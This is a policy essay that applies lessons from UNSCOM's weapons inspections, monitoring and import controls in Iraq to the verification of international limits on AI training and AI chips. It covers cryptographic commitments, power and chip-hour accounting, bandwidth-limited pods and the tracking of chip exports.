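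Duelfer was more concerned with the next inspection. He reported that a few diplomats had argued with the experts and taken Iraq's side, and that Iraq sometimes seemed to raise spurious complaints for the diplomats' benefit. This happened less as the mission went on, but he expected it to return with real surprise visits. Iraq had also insisted on a diplomat in every building, which the procedures did not require. This caused no trouble with 20 diplomats in the country, but before a surprise visit UNSCOM might have had to fly diplomats in, which would have alerted Iraq.

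In the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 April 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1998), Iraq complained that Duelfer had quoted from his report in the *New York Times* before the Council received it. Iraq then submitted observations on his findings, which the UN circulated as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 April 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1998).

Iraq set out its wider case to Council members in June 1998. In Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi's *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (1998), the presidential adviser Amir Al-Saadi argued that UNSCOM had brought the region close to war over a theory that Iraq was hiding weapons, and had found nothing. He said that inspectors visiting the presidential sites had looked for hidden VX and anthrax by sampling soil, air and water and surveying the ground with radar. He complained that Iraq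 was still waiting for the results, which he said would be negative. He was probably right about the sites, since investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. But the visits could not have proved it, because Iraq had had a month beforehand to remove anything it wanted to hide.

Observers might still be worth having at an AI facility, because a government that distrusts the inspectors may accept the word of a diplomat from a country it trusts. The observers should live in the inspected country so that no team has to wait for them, and the chief inspector should be able to start an inspection without them. They would also need technical training. Iraqi officials sometimes objected that a question fell outside the inspectors' mandate, and a diplomat who has never seen a training log could not judge such an objection about an AI facility.

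Disputes that arise during an inspection are harder to plan for. Annan backed the inspectors over the photographs, but Duelfer feared that future chief inspectors would lose authority if Iraq could appeal their decisions to someone above them. At a data center, the chief inspector should have the final word on entering the site and freezing its records, because an operator can delete data faster than anyone can hear an appeal. An outside official could decide what the inspectors may take away, since they could seal a copy and leave it at the site until the decision is made.

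### What an AI facility has to hide

Iraqi officials worried about where information from the presidential sites would go. The inspectors replied that it was totally safe with UNSCOM. Iraq already suspected the inspectors of spying, so this was a weak assurance, and it would be even weaker for an AI developer.

An AI developer's most valuable secret is usually its model weights. Unlike a photograph of a presidential palace, a copy of the weights gives its holder the thing being inspected. An inspectorate that collected weights from several developers would become an obvious target for thieves, and a leak could spread the abilities that the Council wanted to contain. Inspectors should therefore examine weights inside the facility and never carry them out.

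Customer data belongs to people who have done nothing to invite an inspection, such as a hospital's patients in another country. Inspectors will often need only the size and timing of a customer's job. But they cannot promise never to examine its content, because a developer could disguise a forbidden training run as a customer's work.

Trade secrets are difficult for another reason. If a developer has found a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute, its competitors would want to know how. Inspectors need to know too, because the discovery makes a limit on operations much less effective, but an inspector who has understood the method will still know it after leaving.

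A government would have the strongest case for secrecy over its military computing, but it could also hide a forbidden project most easily there. Iraq's security services similarly had legitimate secrets and had helped to hide weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, advises states not to put AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can enter the facilities without seeing the equipment. This would not help if the AI work is itself military.

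### A data center trusted by both sides

Harack and colleagues propose a way for a state to prove that it has followed a rule without showing anyone the underlying data. It depends on a neutral data center that both sides build, maintain and guard together, and on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data. In a common method, the owner combines the data *m* with a secret random number *r* and runs both through a mathematical function *H*:

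*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

If the function is sound, nobody can work out the data from *c*, and the owner cannot find different data that gives the same *c*. The owner can therefore hand over *c* and keep the data private, but cannot later change the data without being caught.

Suppose a state claims that a training run stayed within a limit. During the run, hardware in its data center computes commitments, which are short strings derived from the code, the training data and the weights, and the inspectors receive only these strings. Later, the state sends the code, training data and weights themselves, encrypted, to the neutral data center. Computers there recalculate the strings to confirm that the material is from the run. They then check whether the run stayed within the limit, perhaps by repeating part of the training, and show both sides only the result.

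Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. The first uses the "confidential computing" features that some leading AI chips already have. The second adds new network devices that make commitments about all passing traffic. These devices could be simpler than AI chips and perhaps ready after several months of focused work, but it is unclear how hard or expensive it would be to install them everywhere. Harack and colleagues think rules on data center computations cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

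Inspectors would still have to visit, because a commitment proves that the data has not changed but doesn't prove that the state handed over all of it. They would need to check that the hardware is what the state says it is and that no cable bypasses the devices. An undeclared data center would produce no commitments, so Harack and colleagues rely on satellite images and intelligence to find such sites.

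The results can also leak information. If each test returns only a yes or a no, a thousand tests reveal at most 1,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the 16 trillion bits in a model with a trillion weights. But some secrets, such as the number of chips assigned to a military project or the one setting that makes a new training method work, might fit into 20 or 30 bits. The inspected state would therefore want to examine every test beforehand, while the inspectors would want to keep some tests secret so that nobody could prepare for them. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to show that a secret test does only what its author claims, but accept that these may never be perfect.

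They designed the scheme for states that want an agreement, and a state under a Council mandate may not want one. It could object to the location of the neutral data center, then to its chips, then to each line of its code, much as Iraq objected to the helicopter, the GPS sets and the sketches. The Council would have a better chance if the center already existed and the leading AI powers had trusted it with their own models. Even then, a test will sometimes give an unclear result, and human inspectors would have to return to the site and ask to see the data.

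## Continuous monitoring of dual-use sites

Destroying Iraq's weapons could not stop it from making new ones with equipment it was allowed to keep. Breweries, fertiliser factories and machine shops served ordinary customers but could also have served a weapons programme. In paragraph 10 of resolution 687, the Council therefore made Iraq promise never to rebuild the forbidden programmes, and asked for plans to check that it kept that promise for as long as necessary. The Council approved two plans, one from UNSCOM and one from the IAEA, in resolution 715 on 11 October 1991.

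### Why monitoring started two years late

Iraq's ambassador, al-Anbari, spoke against the plans just before the vote. According to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Twelfth Meeting* (1991), he objected mainly that resolution 687 was about weapons, while UNSCOM's plan also covered civilian factories, laboratories and anything else Iraq might misuse. He complained that UNSCOM could rewrite the annexes, which held most of the detail, without the Council's approval. He called the plan "a new type of occupation" and warned other countries that they might be next.

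David Hannay, the British ambassador, replied that Iraq had only itself to blame for the attention to civilian industry. It had named its nuclear weapons programme "Petrochemicals Project Number 3" and imported parts for a giant gun as pipes for a petrochemical plant. All 15 members then voted for the resolution, including Cuba, Ecuador and Yemen, which had not supported resolution 687.

Al-Anbari was right that the plan was very broad, but a narrower one would not have worked, because a factory can change its product without changing its equipment. His complaint about the annexes was more serious, since no government likes to accept a list that someone else can lengthen. UNSCOM dealt with this fairly well when it revised the annexes in 1995, sending the new text to the Council and waiting 30 days before notifying Iraq so that members had time to stop it. An AI inspectorate would need the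 power to revise its lists too, because a list of chips would go out of date much faster than a list of chemicals.

For two years, Iraq made no declarations under the plans. As part of the same resistance, it refused cameras at the two missile test stands in 1993. A test stand holds an engine still while it fires, so a camera there can show how often Iraq tests engines and for how long. According to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology, Iraq agreed to the cameras after the Council's warning of 18 June and accepted resolution 715 on 26 November.

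Because of the delay, inspectors had no full record of Iraq's civilian industry from the time of the ceasefire. If Iraq had since moved or converted equipment, they would have to work this out from what was left.

### From a declaration to a visit

UNSCOM built most of the system in the ten months after Iraq's acceptance. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994) describes the system as it stood in October 1994, when UNSCOM considered it provisionally operational.

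The system began with Iraq's declarations, which were due every 15 January and 15 July and covered the previous six months. The revised annexes in the United Nations' *Plan for Future Ongoing Monitoring and Verification of Iraq's Compliance* (1995) required Iraq to name each chemical site's owner, describe the site's activities and their funding, and supply a scale diagram showing every entrance and the purpose of every building. Iraq had to send a form even when it had nothing to report, so that UNSCOM inspectors could tell this from a failure to report. The chemicals under monitoring included chlorine, sulphur and isopropanol, a common solvent. The equipment list included items as small as corrosion-resistant pipes with an inner diameter of 12.5 millimetres.

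A team then made a baseline inspection to decide whether and how to monitor the site. At fertiliser plants, for instance, inspectors looked at the plant's capacity, how much of it was normally in use, any unusual processes and how the plant disposed of its waste. An unexplained gap between capacity and output might mean the plant was making something else.

UNSCOM recorded the results in a protocol, a file that listed for later inspectors what was at the site, which items to tag, where to put sensors and what to check on each visit. By October 1994 it had finished protocols for about 30 missile sites, was writing about 50 for chemical sites and expected to need about 75 for biological sites. To do this it had carried out or started 29 inspections in ten months, 24 of them for monitoring, compared with 44 inspections of all kinds in the previous 30 months. Some of the industries were so new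 to UNSCOM that it had to recruit specialists from private companies.

Tags let inspectors recognise a particular item on the next visit. In June 1994 one team took two weeks to tag more than 1,300 permitted missiles whose range Iraq might have been able to extend. The ban began at a range of 150 kilometres, but UNSCOM monitored missiles with a range of over 50, which gave it some warning before Iraq reached the limit. A rule for AI could give similar warning by requiring developers to report training runs above, say, a tenth of the forbidden size.

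UNSCOM planned to inspect up to 10 per cent of the tagged missiles up to three times a year. If Iraq had modified ten of them, one random check of a tenth of the missiles would have missed all ten about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). Three such checks would have missed them all only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30). Small samples can therefore work well if inspectors repeat them and the inspected party cannot predict which items will be chosen.

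Cameras monitored sites between visits. In July 1994 a team installed more than 50 at missile facilities, aimed at places such as test stands and assembly lines. The cameras recorded on site and sent pictures to Baghdad. At one chemical site UNSCOM had four air samplers, and it planned another 20, along with flow meters for production equipment.

All this information went to the Baghdad Monitoring and Verification Centre, on the second floor of the Canal Hotel, where the UN already had offices. Iraq helped with the construction. It put up a 92-metre antenna mast in less than two weeks and renovated the rooms, under the supervision of engineers from another government. UNSCOM planned for about 80 staff, including laboratory workers, interpreters and a German helicopter unit.

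The first four missile monitors started on 17 August and had made more than 40 visits by early October. They compared each site with its protocol, checked the tags, reviewed the camera footage and reported to New York. UNSCOM could send a specialist team if the monitors found a discrepancy.

Monitoring biological sites went less smoothly. Iraq's January 1994 declarations covered 35 sites, but inspectors kept finding equipment that Iraq should have declared. In June one team concluded that eight undeclared sites needed monitoring. Another team had tagged 330 pieces of equipment and arranged for Iraq to give 30 days' notice before moving or altering any of them. By October UNSCOM had received no such notice, yet inspectors had found some tags damaged or missing. This could have been carelessness, and UNSCOM sent a team to find out. But without a tag, inspectors have a harder time proving that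 a machine is the one they saw before.

The rule on notice would be impractical for data centers. If 5 per cent of chips failed each year, a site with 100,000 would replace about 14 a day, and the operator could not wait a month for permission each time. Instead, the operator would need to log each replacement immediately and keep the broken chip until inspectors had seen it.

### What the system could detect

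UNSCOM's monitors had a good chance of noticing visible changes at known sites, such as a new production line or an undeclared engine test. They were much less likely to find a hidden stockpile or a small undeclared laboratory. UNSCOM had flown about 500 aerial inspections by October 1994, which helped but could not show what was growing inside a fermenter.

This weakness came partly from the planned order of work. Amorim's panel explained in 1999 that UNSCOM had expected Iraq to disclose its past programmes fully, and inspectors to dispose of all the forbidden weapons, before monitoring became the main task. UNSCOM therefore did not design the monitoring system to search for weapons, and sent separate teams to do that. One advantage of this division was that the monitors could be less intrusive at ordinary factories.

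The assumption failed most badly in biology. In October 1994 UNSCOM believed it was close to fully understanding Iraq's past programmes, but Iraq still denied ever having had an offensive biological programme. That year inspectors visited sites that made single-cell protein, a microbial product used in animal feed. Iraq also used single-cell protein production as its cover story for Al-Hakam. An inspector could have tagged every fermenter at such a plant and still recorded a false history of it, and a camera would then only have confirmed that the plant looked the same as before.

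UNSCOM also planned to have four resident experts for the 75 biological sites, the same number as for 30 missile sites. Biology seems to have needed more experts per site than missiles, because it was the area where UNSCOM knew least about Iraq's past work and where forbidden work was easiest to hide.

The monitoring probably made it riskier for Iraq to restart weapons production at the sites it covered. The search after the invasion found no stockpiles, which is consistent with this. But it is weak evidence that the monitoring in particular deterred Iraq, because sanctions and the threat of force may have done so too.

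The Amorim panel proposed "reinforced" monitoring that could operate without a full account of Iraq's past weapons programs. Inspectors would assume that Iraq knew how to make forbidden weapons and would use any suitable material it had kept or could obtain. The IAEA had made nearly the same assumption since 1994. UNSCOM would combine its monitoring with the search for old weapons, so that a monitor who found a suspicious document at a factory could follow it up as part of the same work.

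The panel also wanted new baselines, regular inspections of military sites, more inspectors, and regional offices or aircraft to shorten inspectors' journeys. It recommended identifying the steps at which inspectors could detect a revived programme. The 1991 plans already allowed all of this, so it needed no new legal powers, and UNSCOM had never used its plan fully.

Looking for such steps works better for some weapons than others. Iraq could hardly have developed a long-range missile without engine tests, or produced its own bomb material without a large plant, but it could have grown bacteria in equipment it already had. The panel acknowledged that monitoring needed more effort in biology and in some chemical work. It also admitted that even the best system would be useless without Iraqi acceptance. No inspectors were in the country by then, and their old baselines became less useful the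 longer they stayed away.

An AI inspectorate should probably start from the panel's assumption instead of UNSCOM's original one, because it could never be sure that it had found every copy of a model or learned of every past training run. It could assume that the state still had both weights and know-how, and concentrate on steps that are hard to hide, such as collecting many thousands of chips and powering them for weeks. That would help against a new large training run, but much less against someone running a copied model on a few servers.

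### Measuring what a data center does

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that inspectors could count chips and install their own cameras within a year. Jointly guarded gates, to stop chips from leaving unnoticed, might take up to two years. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the study describes in-person inspections and cameras as possible almost immediately.

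These measures correspond to UNSCOM's tags and cameras and have the same limitation. A camera in a data hall can show that nobody has added chips or changed the cables, but not what the chips are computing.

Power meters also exist already, and their readings can put an upper limit on how much computation a site has done. An H100 at its rated speed does about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so a training run of 10^25 operations would need at least 7 × 10^12 joules, or about 1.9 gigawatt-hours. If all the H100s at a site had together used less than that, they could not have completed the run. Lower-precision arithmetic could halve the figure, and newer chips do more operations per joule, so inspectors would have to know which chips were in the building. The method could rule out such a run at many small sites but would be of little use at a large one that uses far more electricity for permitted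 work.

For a large site, inspectors would need job records like those Dean and Larsen propose. Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, the operator would use these records to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. On H100s at 40 per cent use, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 of these chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so verified records covering 91 per cent of them would rule out a run of that size within the month. But an operator could spread the run over a year, in which the site has 876 million chip-hours, and the records would then have to cover more than 99 per cent. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unaccounted-for chip-hours across reporting periods instead of starting again with each report.

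Monitoring the chips themselves would require new equipment. One design puts a small, secure computer next to each AI chip or server, inside a sealed enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The secure computer could count operations, limit which other chips the AI chip communicates with, or save parts of the AI chip's memory to compare with the job records. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Building such functions into the AI chips might take three to five years.

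Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about adding functions to the chips. Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to take part, and once an advanced chip exists, nobody can check its whole structure without destroying it. A government could suspect a rival's monitoring chip of spying and have no good way to find out. This is a strong argument for separate devices, which can be simple enough for both sides to examine. These could sit in the network equipment, as Harack and colleagues propose, or beside the chips.

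### Separating permitted from forbidden work

The simplest distinction to enforce is probably between training a large model and running an existing one, which engineers call inference. Many companies need inference for ordinary services, so a ban on large training runs would have to permit it.

One method closely resembles a baseline inspection in Iraq. An inspector would get temporary access to the code, confirm that some chips were doing permitted inference, and record how their power use varied. Later, the inspector could monitor only the power and look for departures from that pattern. This would protect the operator's secrets most of the time, but the baseline would not last long, because a data center may get a new model or new software several times a year, whereas a fertiliser plant may run the same process for years. An operator willing to train more slowly might also make training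 look more like inference. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to rely on outside measurements against a well-resourced state, particularly if inspectors never see the code.

Physically limiting the chips looks more promising than trying to recognise their behaviour. When many chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange large sets of corrections to its weights, called gradients. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything outside. The pods could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data.

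If each pod's outside connection carried 100 megabits a second, sending text would use only about 4 of them, assuming each of the pod's 128 chips produced 1,000 short pieces of text a second at four bytes each. But a full set of gradients for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes and would take about four and a half hours to send. Ten thousand such exchanges would take five years. A single pod of H100s working alone would also be slow, needing about six years to perform 10^25 operations.

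Inspectors could check the limit with existing network equipment, cameras and visits, without reading any code. The limit would suit a hostile state, where inspectors can rely on little cooperation. But it could hinder permitted work with images and video, which involve far more data than text. It would also become less reliable if developers found ways to train with fewer or smaller exchanges, so inspectors would need to be able to tighten it.

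Chips that could run models but not train them would make monitoring easier. MIRI notes that the market for chips specialised in inference has grown since 2024. These chips would probably be inefficient for large-scale training, but a determined government might still use them that way. A chip that helped inspectors would have to make training impossible or nearly so, and most data centers already contain chips that can both train and run models.

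The line between training and inference is also becoming less useful. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt large numbers of practice tasks, and the chips are doing inference during those attempts. A finished model can be dangerous too. The same pod might help one customer repair software and another break into it, and inspectors could not distinguish the two uses with a meter. If the Council wanted to forbid particular uses, inspectors would need some access to what customers asked and what the model answered, which would raise privacy problems.

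Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, that dual use is harder for AI than it was for chemical weapons, because sarin has no civilian use. But UNSCOM's monitors also had to deal with chlorine, pumps and fermenters, which, like chips, do have civilian uses. The monitors compared a plant's equipment with its declared product, and AI inspectors could similarly compare a data center's chip-hours with the services it sold. If a company said that half its chips served paying customers, but its bills accounted for only a tenth of the work, inspectors would have good reason to return.

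### Automatic alarms

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. They propose making continuous monitoring the first layer of an AI treaty, using data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and information that companies volunteer. On-site inspections would be the second layer, some of them routine and others prompted by an unusual reading or a government's request.

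They also want certain readings to trigger an inspection automatically. Under most treaties, another government has to make an accusation first, and governments tend not to accuse a state with a powerful ally. UNSCOM did not have this problem because it could choose its own targets. An AI inspectorate under a Council mandate could have the same right, but an automatic rule might still protect its director from pressure to ignore a warning.

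But false alarms could make the system unworkable. Suppose inspectors monitored 155 data centers, the same as the number of protocols UNSCOM planned in 1994, and each site set off a false alarm on 1 per cent of days. That would mean about 566 false alarms a year, whereas UNSCOM expected its missile group to make just over 150 visits a year. Inspectors would therefore have to respond to most alarms with a simpler step first, such as requesting that day's job records, and travel only if the reply was unsatisfactory. They should also make some visits without any alarm, because an operator who learned what triggered an inspection could try to stay just below the threshold.

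### Resident monitors and resident evaluators

Resident inspectors have worked in different ways. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. UNSCOM's monitors lived in Baghdad and drove out to many sites, so they saw each one only occasionally.

The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would bring inspectors closer to the work than either arrangement did, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The act would also require companies to report incidents, fine them for violations and allow the government to stop a dangerous model in an emergency (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline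 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

An evaluator inside a company could watch a training run as it happened and ask an engineer about it the same afternoon. In Iraq, monitors might have had to reconstruct similar events from a camera recording and a months-old declaration. The evaluators would also have the backing of a regulator and the courts, whereas UNSCOM had to go to the Council whenever Iraq refused.

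AI evaluators would mainly judge what a model can do and whether it is safe, while UNSCOM's monitors checked what equipment was there and how Iraq was using it. A company could give evaluators full access to its best-known model and train another in a building they never visited. Someone would still have to check the chips, power use and computing-job records at all the company's sites.

UNSCOM generally planned to replace its resident experts every three or six months, and hoped that many would return for further tours, which would give it fresh observers who already knew the sites. An AI evaluator might need most of the first three months to learn a company's internal tools, so the tours would have to be longer. But evaluators who stay for years may start to see the company's problems as their own, so having them return after a break is a reasonable compromise.

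The Council could not rely on American evaluators to monitor American companies, because China would see them as employees of the US government, and the US would see Chinese evaluators in China the same way. But if the companies already had secure offices and working accounts for their own government's evaluators, they could provide the same for international inspectors more quickly. UNSCOM's first resident monitors started work nine months after Iraq accepted the plan, and their offices took another month to renovate.

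## Monitoring of imports and exports

UNSCOM's monitors could tag a machine only if they knew it was in Iraq. Most of the equipment they wanted to watch came from abroad, so the Council also asked in resolution 715 of October 1991 for a way to track sales to Iraq. It did not approve one until March 1996.

Iraq's weapons programmes depended heavily on imports. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* counts more than 200 foreign suppliers that sold critical goods to the chemical, biological and missile programmes before 1990. About 95 per cent of the precursor chemicals for Iraq's chemical weapons came from abroad. Some of the suppliers knew what they were helping to build, but many did not.

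### How Iraq got around export licences

Several governments began to require export licences for certain chemicals in 1984, after a UN mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq War. Controls on biological equipment and missile technology followed later in the decade. These controls seriously hindered Iraq's weapons programmes. The chemical programme ran short of precursors, and the biological programme failed to buy the large fermenters it wanted, so it took equipment from civilian plants.

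Iraq also moved its orders to countries that had no controls. Where it still needed a licence, it used brokers with false end-user certificates, which state who will use the goods. The certificates named companies in third countries, and the goods passed through several freight handlers before an Iraqi firm collected them in a neighbouring state. Iraq got more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors this way. UNMOVIC concluded that licences based only on certificates could not fully prevent this, because nobody checked where the goods ended up.

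Iraq's supply chains left records with banks, shippers and manufacturers. Inspectors once used the original packaging of materials they had found in Iraq to trace a supplier, which told them how much bacterial growth medium it had sold. They used these figures to press Iraq into admitting its offensive biological programme in 1995.

### The gyroscopes in the Tigris

Iraq was still buying missile parts abroad while the UN was designing its import controls. On 10 November 1995 Jordan, acting on an intelligence tip, seized 240 Russian gyroscopes and accelerometers on their way to Iraq. These instruments measure a missile's rotation and acceleration so that it can steer. Ekéus, then head of UNSCOM, told Middle East Quarterly that gyroscopes were a bottleneck in Iraq's efforts to build missiles beyond the permitted range.

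*The Mystery of the Sunken Gyros* (Orlov and Potter, 1998) traced the guidance parts to a plant near Moscow that dismantled submarine-launched nuclear missiles. A Palestinian-Jordanian businessman, Wi'am Gharbiya, had arranged to buy 80 sets of guidance instruments there. A Russian front company took delivery, another firm described the goods to customs as "micromotors", and an airline flew them to Amman. Part of the consignment had reached Baghdad by late July 1995. On 15 August, a week after Hussein Kamel defected, the head of an Iraqi missile centre ordered at least some of the parts thrown into the Tigris. Iraqi divers directed by UNSCOM pulled more than 200 instruments and components out of the river that December.

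By Orlov and Potter's count, about 180 gyroscopes and accelerometers were still missing after the recovery, enough for some 30 missiles. Iraq had also just given UNSCOM a missile declaration that it called final. The declaration mentioned none of Iraq's recent purchases abroad, according to UNSCOM's *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995).

Russia prosecuted nobody over the gyroscopes, which investigators treated as scrap metal. Russia had supported the embargo, but it had no domestic law or regulation against breaking the embargo until November 1997. Even when the Council has made a decision, customs officers and prosecutors need a national law to apply. An AI mandate should therefore set a deadline for every exporting state to make unreported chip sales a crime, and require each state to report when it has done so.

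### One shipment under resolution 1051

The rules for the new mechanism are in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (1995). The Council approved them unanimously on 27 March 1996 in resolution 1051.

Suppose an Iraqi pesticide factory wanted to import a 200-litre glass-lined reactor vessel, which could also be used to make nerve agents. The United Nations had rewritten its lists of dual-use items in 1995 so that customs officers would know exactly what was covered, and the lists included corrosion-resistant reactor vessels of 50 litres or more. Iraq would therefore fill in a form naming the supplier, the vessel, the factory and the expected shipment date. It would give the form to the monitoring centre in Baghdad, which would forward it to a joint unit that UNSCOM and the IAEA ran at UN headquarters in New York.

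The joint unit would give the transaction a number, which Iraq would pass to the supplier. Before the vessel was shipped, the supplier's government would send its own form to New York. The shared number let the unit match the two forms even if Iraq had written "mixing tank" and the supplier "glass-lined reactor". Copies of the contract and shipping papers had to travel with the vessel inside Iraq. Inspectors could examine the vessel at the border or at the factory, tag it and add it to the site's file. The resident monitors would then check it on their visits.

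The joint unit had no power to forbid a sale. The mechanism was meant to provide information in good time, and each government could decide whether to require a licence as well. If Iraq seemed to be buying more than its civilian industry needed, the inspectors would first ask it to stop, and then advise all states not to sign new contracts. Only a small group of items, mostly chemicals with little use outside weapons, needed UNSCOM's advance consent.

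If inspectors found an item that Iraq should have reported but had not, they would presume, without having to prove it, that Iraq had bought the item for a forbidden purpose, and they could have it destroyed or removed. They could also use no-notice inspections to look for such items, and make Iraq hold a consignment unopened until they arrived. The drafters pointed out that no other system of export controls came with inspection rights like these.

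Goods that changed destination on the way were harder to monitor. A country does not usually count goods in transit as imports, so it may have no record of what they are. Under the new rules, a country had to notify the joint unit about listed goods in transit or in a customs warehouse, but only once it learned that they were now going to Iraq. The rule would not have exposed the gyroscopes by itself, because their papers gave Jordan as the destination and Jordan would still have needed the tip it received.

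Only UNSCOM and the IAEA could see the notices, since a contract can reveal a company's prices, customers and plans. UNMOVIC found in *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) that governments shared their most sensitive information only after they had seen that the inspectors could protect it, and that some still refused to disclose how far they had helped Iraq's weapons programmes.

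### Oil-for-food

The Council designed this system for the time after sanctions, when Iraq could trade freely. Under the UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (1996), the sanctions committee would keep deciding on every listed item until sanctions ended. Iraq had to start sending notices within 60 days. Other states would start once the Secretary-General and the head of the IAEA were satisfied that those states were ready, a question they addressed in the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1996 from the Secretary-General and the Director-General* (1996). Exporting governments also received a two-volume guide, UNSCOM and IAEA's *Handbook for notifications of exports to Iraq* (1996).

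Most of the notified goods entered Iraq through the oil-for-food programme, which the Council authorised in April 1995. Iraq could at first sell up to $1 billion of oil every 90 days. According to the text reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and the UN spent part of the money on humanitarian goods that the sanctions committee had approved. The Secretary-General also needed authenticated confirmation that the goods had arrived. The UN therefore had records of payment and delivery for these imports, as well as the two notices.

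UNSCOM (1998) reported in April that it had received notice of only about 50 transactions in six months, and that some supplier governments still did not understand what they had to report. It already thought that following its procedures in full would take far more resources. By October, UNSCOM (1998) had five import inspectors in Iraq and had received about 60 notices in the latest six months. Some of the listed goods were very common. Iraq held more than 2 million tonnes of sulphur, and the biological list included crop sprayers, which were used on farms all over the country. UNSCOM expected such imports to grow dramatically once sanctions eased, and was considering higher thresholds for some items.

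In May 2002 the Council changed the approval procedure by adopting the Goods Review List. Until then the sanctions committee could hold up almost any contract. According to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, the new rules gave a UN office ten working days to review and register each application before passing it to UNMOVIC and the IAEA. If those two bodies found no listed items, the office approved the sale. Contracts with listed items still went to the committee. This was a licensing system with a much shorter list, and the notices under resolution 1051 continued alongside it.

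The sanctions lasted until after the invasion, so notification was never tested without them. An exporter who failed to notify also risked breaking the embargo, which was a stronger reason to comply than the notification requirement itself. An AI inspectorate could not assume that notification without sanctions would work as well as it did in Iraq.

### What Iraq bought outside the system

UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq used any declared import for a forbidden programme between 1996 and 1998. UNMOVIC (2006) wrote that the system had given a high degree of confidence that dual-use goods were not diverted. This is a good result, but it covers only reported goods. Inspectors also came across listed items that had never gone through the system. Iraq said that its factories had bought them on the "local market", meaning from private Iraqi traders who imported them.

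These traders became much more important after the inspectors left. The United Nations reported that Iraq stopped sending notices after 15 December 1998, while supplier governments continued to send theirs. The joint system therefore had only the suppliers' record of each transaction and nobody in Iraq to look for the goods. Iraq kept filling in its own forms, however, and gave UNMOVIC the whole backlog in 2002.

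Between 1999 and 2002 an Iraqi state company used two trading firms to import at least 380 SA-2 anti-aircraft missile engines for the Al Samoud 2, a missile that UNMOVIC judged in February 2003 to be prohibited. The company was also buying guidance equipment. American-led investigators later found that Iraq's military industry had been setting up front companies since 1991, and that intelligence officers held management posts in the most important ones. Iraq paid for much of this trade with oil sold outside the UN programme, so those purchases did not appear in the UN's account.

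Iraq bought corrosion-resistant chemical equipment and DNA sequencers without UN authorisation, but UNMOVIC found that it had used them for permitted purposes. The presumption in resolution 1051 would have been wrong about these items, but it was still a sensible rule, because without it Iraq could have kept anything whose purpose inspectors could not prove. An unreported machine was nevertheless weak evidence of a secret weapons programme, because Iraq had other reasons to avoid a slow and intrusive approval process. Similarly, a company that smuggles AI chips may only want to run a chatbot, so inspectors should be able to seize the chips without claiming to have found a forbidden training run.

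### Following AI chips

AI chips should be easier to track than chemical equipment. One American company, Nvidia, designs most of the advanced ones, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those sold outside China. The chips usually reach the buyer inside larger machines. A hundred thousand chips fit into 12,500 servers of eight or about 1,400 racks of 72, so a few dozen inspectors could tag all the machines in weeks.

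The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022, although in January 2026 it began to consider licences for one of them, Nvidia's H200, case by case. Smugglers have used methods similar to Iraq's. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying to suppliers about who would use about $390 million worth of servers, which had been sent on to Malaysia. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Some of its members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At roughly $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, which could perform 10^25 operations in about two months.

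A system like the one in resolution 1051 would add a second record to the licence by requiring the receiving government to report the chips too. Inspectors would compare both notices with the serial numbers in the racks. If exporting governments fail to report 10 per cent of shipments and the importing state fails to report 20 per cent, only 2 per cent will escape both notices, provided the failures are unrelated. But smugglers arrange for both to fail together. If the importing state hides every shipment that the exporters miss, the full 10 per cent will escape. Two notices are therefore much better for detecting careless omissions than for detecting concealment by a government that is working with the smugglers.

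The rule would also have to cover sales to more countries than resolution 1051 did. That resolution required exporters to report only goods going to Iraq, and a chip smuggler would declare a different destination. It would be safer to have chipmakers report every large sale worldwide and each later owner report any resale. Inspectors could then start from the number of chips made and look for any that were missing. The Council has imposed duties on all states before. Resolution 1540 of 2004, for example, required them to control exports of materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would object if Taiwan filed notices as a government. The notices would probably have to come from the companies or through the United States.

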